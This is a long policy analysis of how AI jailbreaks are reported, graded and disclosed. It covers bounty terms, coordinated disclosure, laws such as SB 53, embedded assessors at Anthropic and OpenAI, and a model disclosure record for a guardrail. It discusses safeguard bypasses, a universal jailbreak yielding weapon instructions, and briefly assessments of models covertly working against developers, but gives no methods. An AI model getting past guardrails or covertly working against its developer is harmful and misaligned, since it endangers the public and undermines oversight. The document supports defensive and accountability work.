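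Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system for jailbreaks in November 2026, modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws.

### Developers grading themselves

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers decide how serious their own failures are, often by rules they don't publish. A company that advertises its model's resistance to attack has a reason to understate its failures. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release. Even with these contacts, Barton-Cooper and Gleave write, developers dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. One company may put a flaw in its top severity category while another shows little interest in it.

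In another dispute over Fable 5, a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken the model. Anthropic examined the examples and, according to SecurityWeek, concluded that Fable had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic may well have been right, but readers had to trust its account because only the company had evidence such as records of what the model had written.

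Having someone other than the developer grade a failure doesn't guarantee a neutral grade. The US government had its own disputes with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk in March. Sacks said the earlier disputes had nothing to do with the export controls, but outsiders can't verify that. A competitor would have an obvious conflict of interest, and a testing firm that wants more work from the developer might have one too.

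Public grading rules reduce the problem no matter who does the grading. Under the CJS scale, a critic can challenge a particular score instead of arguing about whether a jailbreak is "serious". Capability gain is the easiest score to check, because a critic can give the same task to other models, but people outside the company need the report to do this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers who disagree with a grade should be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to publish how often it did so.

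### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

Someone who discovers a jailbreak may have no suitable place to report it. The table lists the main options that Barton-Cooper and Gleave described in August 2026.

| Developer and subject | Who can report | What they may disclose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | People accepted into a bounty programme who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Nothing without the company's consent |
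| Anthropic: cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone, without payment | Findings, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic; they may also tell other affected developers |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI: jailbreaks in general | No formal programme | No terms for jailbreak reports |

The bounties' confidentiality terms are broad. Anthropic's cover "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)", and OpenAI's cover all prompts, completions, findings and communications. The terms also leave unclear whether a participant who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the others.

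Some researchers refuse to sign the agreements that bounty programmes require. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, many comments on the forum Hacker News were critical, and one person with relevant interests wrote that an agreement in this area was "a lot to ask". People outside the programmes can publish a jailbreak they find, keep it to themselves or sell it. They may also fear punishment for reporting it, because testing for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's usage rules.

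Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme to pressure after the suspension, since the company kept its weapons programme closed. Anthropic announced the open programme on the day the controls were lifted, which fits their explanation. The company may instead have treated the two programmes differently because a leaked jailbreak for biological weapons could do more lasting damage than one for finding software flaws. But that risk would justify withholding the prompts and answers, not the fact that a flaw had existed and the company had fixed it.

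Reporting is harder still at companies without a programme. Google offers a "thumbs-down" button and a form for legal complaints, but neither lets the user explain how a jailbreak works, and neither guarantees a reply. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, provides an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

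### What 264 vendors accept

These examples come from a few large developers. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied a wider group in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, taking 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They collected any policy each company had on reporting flaws, with data up to August 2025.

One study found no public reporting channel at 36% of the companies it examined, and only 18% of the companies mentioned AI in their policies. The share without a channel was only 8% among companies that build models but 68% among those that sell data science platforms, though those platforms are often harder for attackers to reach.

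About 67% of the policies that mentioned AI included a safe harbour, a promise of legal protection for people who test in good faith, compared with 18% of the other policies. Those that mentioned AI were also about twice as likely to commit to a response time, but they varied widely in which flaws they accepted reports of.

| Kind of flaw | Policies that mention it | Policies that accept it |
|---|---|---|
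| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 |
| Copying the model (extraction) | 10 | 9 |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 |

The counts are small, so the difference between 9 of 10 and 10 of 14 means little, but the difference between extraction and jailbreaking is much larger. This may be partly because the company loses its intellectual property in an extraction, while the victims of a jailbreak are usually other people, so companies are more willing to hear about extraction. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents and found that most real incidents involved harmful content, which many policies exclude.

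In their policies, companies gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. Meta said that some problems can't be reproduced consistently, and OpenAI said that some can't be fixed directly. Other companies considered the flaws normal behaviour for a language model or saw no measurable effect on security.

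Google's argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session comes from traditional security, where the main worry is that one user might reach another's data. The argument works for a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear, but not for one that helps the user attack a power station, because that harm happens outside the session. If a flaw is hard to fix, a company has reason to promise less about fixing it, but if it refuses the report, it can't block even the worst cases.

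### How software companies handle reports

Software companies once had similar arguments with researchers, and the usual compromise is now coordinated disclosure. The researcher reports the flaw privately, and the company confirms it and prepares a patch. Both sides keep the flaw secret for a limited period, often a few months, and then publish it, so no single company can suppress the finding for ever. If a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can tell them all and organise a joint release. CERT/CC, based at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this work since 1988.

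Much of the process for disclosing software flaws would also suit jailbreaks. One technique often works on several companies' models, just as the Log4j flaw affected thousands of products, so a coordinator would be useful. Fixes can reach users faster than software patches, which customers have to install, because a developer that hosts its own model can add a classifier for everyone at once. Jailbreaks might therefore need to be kept secret for less time.

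The comparison with software flaws is weaker in other respects. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that flaws in learned models are often harder to pin down than those in software, though they can be easy to exploit. After a repair, a developer can usually show only that a jailbreak now works less often, and the repair may block harmless requests too. The researcher and the developer would therefore have to agree on what counts as fixed, such as a maximum success rate for the original technique and reasonable variations of it.

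A report is harder to confirm when the jailbreak works only some of the time. Suppose a jailbreak works on 20% of attempts and an engineer tries it three times. The chance that all three attempts fail is 0.8³, or about 51%, so the engineer could easily reject a correct report. With ten attempts, the chance that all fail drops to about 11%. A report therefore needs to state how many attempts the researcher made and how many succeeded. Inconsistent results are a poor reason to exclude jailbreaks altogether, because an attacker can also try repeatedly.

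Evidence of a jailbreak can itself be dangerous. A researcher can usually prove a software flaw with a harmless demonstration, such as making the victim's computer open its calculator. But the proof that a model will explain how to make a weapon may be the explanation it gave. Developers therefore need a secure way to receive such evidence, and some of it should stay secret even after they fix the flaw.

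The last steps of the process hardly work for open-weight models, because the developer can release a safer version but can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

### British advice for disclosure programmes

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI have considered how to adapt software practice in UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*. They drew partly on AISI's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents. They welcome both paid bounties and unpaid disclosure programmes, but set conditions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they recommend that developers:

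- define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success
- review the guardrails internally, and deal with the weaknesses they find, before inviting the public
- make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique identifiers and tools for sharing a conversation

They also want developers to have mature security and disclosure processes first, because otherwise staff may mishandle the reports, as Rowe explains in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*. Sorting reports can take a lot of work, and a programme makes a model safer only if somebody acts on the results. The agencies left several questions open, including how to grade a bypass without knowing where a customer will use the model, and how public a programme should be. The CJS scale is one attempt to answer the first question, though it takes little account of the particular product.

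### Narrower agreements and a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes immediately:

1. Limit confidentiality to full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period, and could tell governments and other affected developers at any time.
2. Publish the rules for grading severity in enough detail for an expert to apply them.
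3. Accept reports all year and on every severe kind of harm, instead of running short contests on particular products.
4. Share jailbreaks and repairs routinely with other developers. The Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement for this among its members, but outsiders don't know how much they use it.

The first change would probably achieve the most for the least risk. It withholds material that an attacker could use, and Anthropic already allows something similar for cybersecurity. Detailed grading rules for biological weapons would be riskier to publish, so a developer could show the most sensitive parts only to vetted experts.

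As a longer-term measure, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. It would vet the people who submit jailbreaks, grade each report by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period of secrecy, it would help the researcher publish, pay a reward from a fund the developers provide, and release statistics on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long fixes take for each model.

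In July 2026 a group from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released a first version of the reporting system. The open-source tool, called FLARE-AI, sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process, so a researcher who gets no answer from a developer can at least bring in a coordinator with decades of experience. The project is at an early stage, and developers can still choose not to take part. Separately, Anthropic has promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to let it test the fixes.

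A clearinghouse would also be a target for thieves and hostile governments, because it would hold working jailbreaks for many models. It could reduce the risk by deleting prompts once the failures are fixed and by keeping the most dangerous outputs with the specialists who check them.

Enforcing deadlines for fixes may be a harder problem. Software companies meet their deadlines in large part because they know that researchers will eventually publish any flaw they ignore. A responsible coordinator can't threaten to publish a jailbreak that still works and gets a model to help with biological weapons. It could instead announce which developer has missed the deadline to fix a severe flaw, without describing the method, and give the details to a government that can act on them.

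## What transparency about guardrails would require

A developer that wants to be more open has to decide what to tell whom. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager has little use for a classifier's architecture, but an inspector needs more than a one-page summary to check the guardrails.

### Who needs to know what

Disclosure can cover a guardrail's rules (what it should block), its mechanism (how it works), its measured performance and its known failures. People need different combinations of this information because they make different decisions.

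| Audience | What they have to decide | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Whether to rely on an answer, appeal against a block or go elsewhere | The general rules, a notice when a guardrail acts, and a way to challenge it |
| Business customers | Whether the product suits their work, and what protection to add | False positive rates for their kind of work, a list of the guardrails included, and notice of changes |
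| Independent researchers | Whether the developer's published claims are right | Test methods, error rates, and permission to run their own tests |
| Appointed assessors | Whether the developer's conclusions follow from its evidence | All the relevant evidence, including the classifiers and unredacted reports |
| Regulators | Whether to investigate, fine or restrict the developer | Full risk assessments, serious incidents and a record of changes |
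| The public | Whether to trust the developer, and whether to want stricter laws | Overall performance, the number and severity of failures, and who checked them |

A hospital choosing a coding assistant learns little from an average block rate, because the classifiers will block its security engineers far more often than they block most users. The hospital also needs to know which protections come with the API, since some of Anthropic's protections are only in its own app.

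The public usually can't evaluate the evidence directly, and some of it has to stay secret. In the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5, outsiders could read neither Amazon's report nor the government's assessment. An assessor whom both sides accepted could have read both documents and, without describing how the workaround worked, told the public whether it gave access to the model's full cyber abilities.

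### What the law requires

California and the European Union require some disclosure about severe risks. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires a large developer of frontier models to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). New York is due to follow on January 1, 2027, when its RAISE Act takes effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that bring it close to California's law.

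The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding.

| | Published | For the authorities | Grounds for redacting the public version | Must the developer explain a redaction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk | Summaries of the risks from internal use; critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Yes, as far as the reason for the redaction allows; it must also keep the full text for five years |
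| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same as in California | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Modelled on California's | Modelled on California's |
| Code of Practice (EU) | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | The full framework and model reports; serious incidents | Keeping safety measures effective; sensitive commercial information | The Code's measure on publication doesn't require it |

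The EU's AI Office gets the fullest documents, because signatories can withhold parts only where national security law requires it. California's SB 53 gives the public more help in judging redactions. A developer has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, so readers can at least tell whether the reason was trade secrecy or security.

None of the three specifically requires a developer to publish a guardrail's detection rate or false positive rate. A California developer must describe how it uses outsiders to assess its safety measures, but a general description is enough. The state's definition of a critical safety incident seems to leave out a universal jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone. Because SB 53 is about catastrophes, such as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, it has little to do with guardrails against fraud or self-harm.

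Under SB 53, California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation. It is hard to show, for example, that a developer broke a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a published error rate would be much easier to test against that rule than a general assurance.

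In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although the order can't by itself repeal a state statute. The federal government has also sought voluntary commitments. By October 2026 companies had signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

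### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders work inside their companies in autumn 2026. An embedded assessor can read a company's confidential material and publish conclusions about it.

In October, Anthropic began hosting six staff from METR, a non-profit evaluator. They have company equipment and workspace, and their access is comparable to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*).

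A month later, OpenAI named four assessors, who work on narrower questions, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the organisations' own announcements, some quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Size or length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | First assessment: how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Six people | No veto; Anthropic may redact non-public information |
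| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a further test of its monitors is planned | One training run in the first phase | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people, four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
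| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What models' internal activity reveals during training | An ongoing collaboration | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Few of these projects examine the guardrails that stop users from misusing a product. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Apollo's work on detection and the planned test of OpenAI's monitors come closest, but both mainly address models that misbehave on their own initiative. For guardrails against weapons or cyberattacks, outsiders still depend mostly on government institutes and specialists such as SecureBio, which also works with Anthropic.

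### Access and publication

METR's recent work at Anthropic suggests that deeper access can lead to heavier redaction. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. They had read only the company's internal report, and Anthropic removed nothing from the review. Two weeks later, METR published an assessment based on much more extensive access. Anthropic could not veto it, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

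Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." That reason is commercial and possibly also about safety, since Anthropic has called for the whole industry to slow down. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see roughly where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR about what is missing.

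The same work shows how much a public summary can leave out. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but a reader would not have guessed how close it was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

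A developer could say that a guardrail "meets our standard" when it does so by a similarly narrow margin. An assessor who has seen the private figures can report that the margin is narrow without revealing the figures.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any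 substantive conversation.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. These rules protect OpenAI against rumour, but they make it harder for an employee to point an assessor towards a problem the company hasn't noticed. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

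By early December the limits were affecting the work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, and that Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. The public knows this because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain its own limits, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Transluce has a similar right, and will publish which access requests OpenAI approved or declined. It will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than the company's managers will see what the public version leaves out.

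Another of OpenAI's principles is that it should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is sensible for a working jailbreak, provided the delay has a limit.

### Whether the assessors are independent

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority, whereas a bank can't send its supervisor away. Gyges also considers METR understaffed for the job and too close to the people it examines. An accountant would probably have to decline an audit over connections like those METR has disclosed: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them.

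The criticism is strongest against treating METR as a substitute for a regulator. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold, which a captured assessor probably wouldn't have done. But METR can only report a problem, and nobody outside Anthropic has to act on the report.

Financial independence also varies. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and has to approve the staff. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire apparently declined. Goodfire's findings may be very useful to OpenAI's engineers, but they are weaker evidence for the public than an assessment designed for publication.

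Each assessor with access to secrets is another place from which someone could steal them. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and systematically probed its public systems in May. They tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally exposed, but failed. METR believes they got no sensitive information, and it has increased its spending on security. METR (2026) had explained in February that it separates sensitive projects internally, so that only the researchers evaluating a non-public model can see that model's answers. These incidents are a good reason to give assessors access on the developer's own premises and equipment, as both companies now do. Developers have had intrusions too, so the incidents do little to justify refusing access.

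### Verdicts or evidence

Assessors disagree about what they should publish. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators publicly confirm or refute them. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this is premature for the risk that AI systems escape human control, because companies' claims are too vague to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants assessors to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can.

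Published evidence would let other companies copy what works and let scientists with no stake in a company's growth join the debate. It would also expose evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to developers, which matters a good deal when developers choose their own assessors. If an assessor publishes only the conclusion that "the safeguards are adequate", readers can't tell how careful the investigation was.

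Apollo's approach suits guardrails against misuse better than it suits loss of control, because a tester can count how many harmful requests a classifier catches and how many hours it takes to find a jailbreak. The developers' claims are still often too vague to test, but adding a number would usually fix this.

### What the published frameworks contain

The safety frameworks that SB 53 now requires are mostly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

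The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, including guardrails | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

An imaginary company that combined the best practices of the real ones would score 54% overall, three times the median, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another. But it would still score only 39% for analysing risks. Every real company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition.

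These scores measure written commitments, so a company with a poor document could have excellent guardrails, or the reverse. The scoring also involved judgement and used a benchmark that one of the study's researchers had helped develop. The companies' policies look much better when they are checked only for whether they mention a subject. In December 2025, METR found that all twelve policies it compared included measures for safe deployment and some form of accountability. The two results differ because the scores also depended on how specific the promises were.

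Some commitments had also weakened over time without a clear explanation. The SaferAI study points out that without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable update from a retreat.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scored companies on 100 indicators covering how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, but the index had changed its indicators and added companies, so the fall doesn't mean that each company became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can satisfy nearly all the indicators, although IBM doesn't sell the models that attackers would most like to misuse.

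### A minimum disclosure for one guardrail

A useful public record for one guardrail could fit on a page. The example below uses invented numbers for an invented classifier that blocks help with cyberattacks.

| Item | Example entry | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Finding a universal jailbreak should take a skilled person more than 40 hours on average | How much effort to expect |
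| Threat assumed | Individuals and small criminal groups, but not state agencies | Little |
| Conditions tested | Typed text, files and tool use; English, Spanish and Chinese; up to 50 turns | Which conditions nobody tested |
| Testers' access | The full policy and live classifier labels; account bans switched off | Little |
| Hours spent | 600, by six people from two outside firms; half before repairs and half after | How thoroughly others have searched |
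| Error rates | Caught 94% of harmful test requests (95% interval: 89% to 97%); blocked 0.06% of harmless ones (0.046% to 0.077%) | Roughly how often a known technique might work |
| Known failures | Two universal jailbreaks before repairs, the first after 45 hours; both fixed and retested with paraphrases | That such jailbreaks have existed |
| Date and version | Classifier 12 on model 3.1, tested in November 2026 | When to try old attacks again |

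The error rates need intervals because they come from samples. Suppose the classifier blocked 60 of 100,000 harmless requests. Another sample of the same size could easily have produced 46 or 77, and the interval in the table covers that range.

The detection rate is more complicated. Suppose the testers used 1,000 harmful prompts and the classifier caught 940. If every prompt were an independent trial, the interval would run from about 92% to 95%. But testers usually make such a set by applying a few techniques to many requests, and prompts that share a technique tend to succeed or fail together. The effective number of prompts is

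*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the number of prompts, *k* is how many share each technique, and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 50 techniques, *k* is 20. If ρ is 0.3, the 1,000 prompts are worth only about 149 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 89% and 97%. A developer that published the narrower interval would be overstating what it knows.

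Reporting the hours of testing helps readers interpret the results. Testers found two universal jailbreaks in the 300 hours before the repairs, or one every 150 hours, and none in the 300 hours afterwards. When testers find nothing, a rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at three divided by the hours of testing, so testers could still find a jailbreak in the repaired classifier every 100 hours on average. This supports the claim that the classifier meets its 40-hour requirement, at least against testers like these, but it doesn't show that the repairs made the classifier any stronger. A reader who saw only "no universal jailbreaks found" would probably assume that the repairs had strengthened it.

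### The security objection, item by item

Most of the entries would give an attacker little help. Anyone can guess that a consumer product isn't built to stop an intelligence agency, and knowing the testers' access mostly helps readers interpret the hours. A low number of hours might encourage somebody to try an attack, but customers would also take it as a warning, and the developer could fix the problem by paying for more testing. Attackers could learn from the version number that something has changed, but they could also find that out by resending an old prompt.

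Disclosing the test conditions is riskier. This example doesn't mention speech, so an attacker might try spoken requests first. But trying one takes almost no effort, while a hospital that wants a voice assistant can't easily find out that nobody tested speech. Savoldi and colleagues' review of speech models showed that such omissions are common. If a developer thinks a gap is too dangerous to reveal, it should test that condition or switch the feature off.

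Overall error rates are safe enough to publish, but a breakdown by technique should go only to assessors. Customers need a breakdown of false positives by profession or task, which reveals much less about how to get past the classifier.

Disclosing known failures requires the most care. The developer can publish how many there are, how severe they are and whether each has been fixed. It should share the prompts that trigger them with assessors, and also with the authorities if a failure is severe. Unfixed failures are harder to handle, because even a vague description could prompt attackers to look for them. The developer could report such a failure privately at once, then add it to the public record when it is fixed or after a set period, whichever comes first. The public entry would still omit how to trigger the failure.

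Existing documents contain much of this. The GPT-5.6 system card covers most of the entries, but it gives no number for the requirement, and it reports the monitor's detection rates without its false positives. For its retrained biology classifier, Anthropic published figures on false positives but not detection rates. Since each company has published a kind of figure that the other left out, it is hard to argue that either kind is too dangerous to release.

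### Keeping the record honest

Once error rates are public, a developer has a reason to choose easy tests, such as last year's jailbreaks. An assessor could reduce this problem by writing part of the test set and keeping it private, as long as the developer doesn't train on it. Two developers' detection rates would be comparable only if both used the same private set, and comparing their false positive rates would also require a shared sample of ordinary traffic.

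The record would also go out of date quickly, so a reasonable rule would be to add a new entry whenever a change moves either error rate outside its published interval, and to keep the old entries online. Outsiders could then see whether a guardrail had become weaker, which is hard to do with the frameworks.

Someone who has seen the private evidence should confirm that the public page is a fair summary. As a precedent, METR read both the redacted and unredacted versions of an Anthropic risk report and judged the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement reveals nothing about how a guardrail works. If the assessor can't honestly make it, the public record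 should list the entries that depend on evidence readers can't see.
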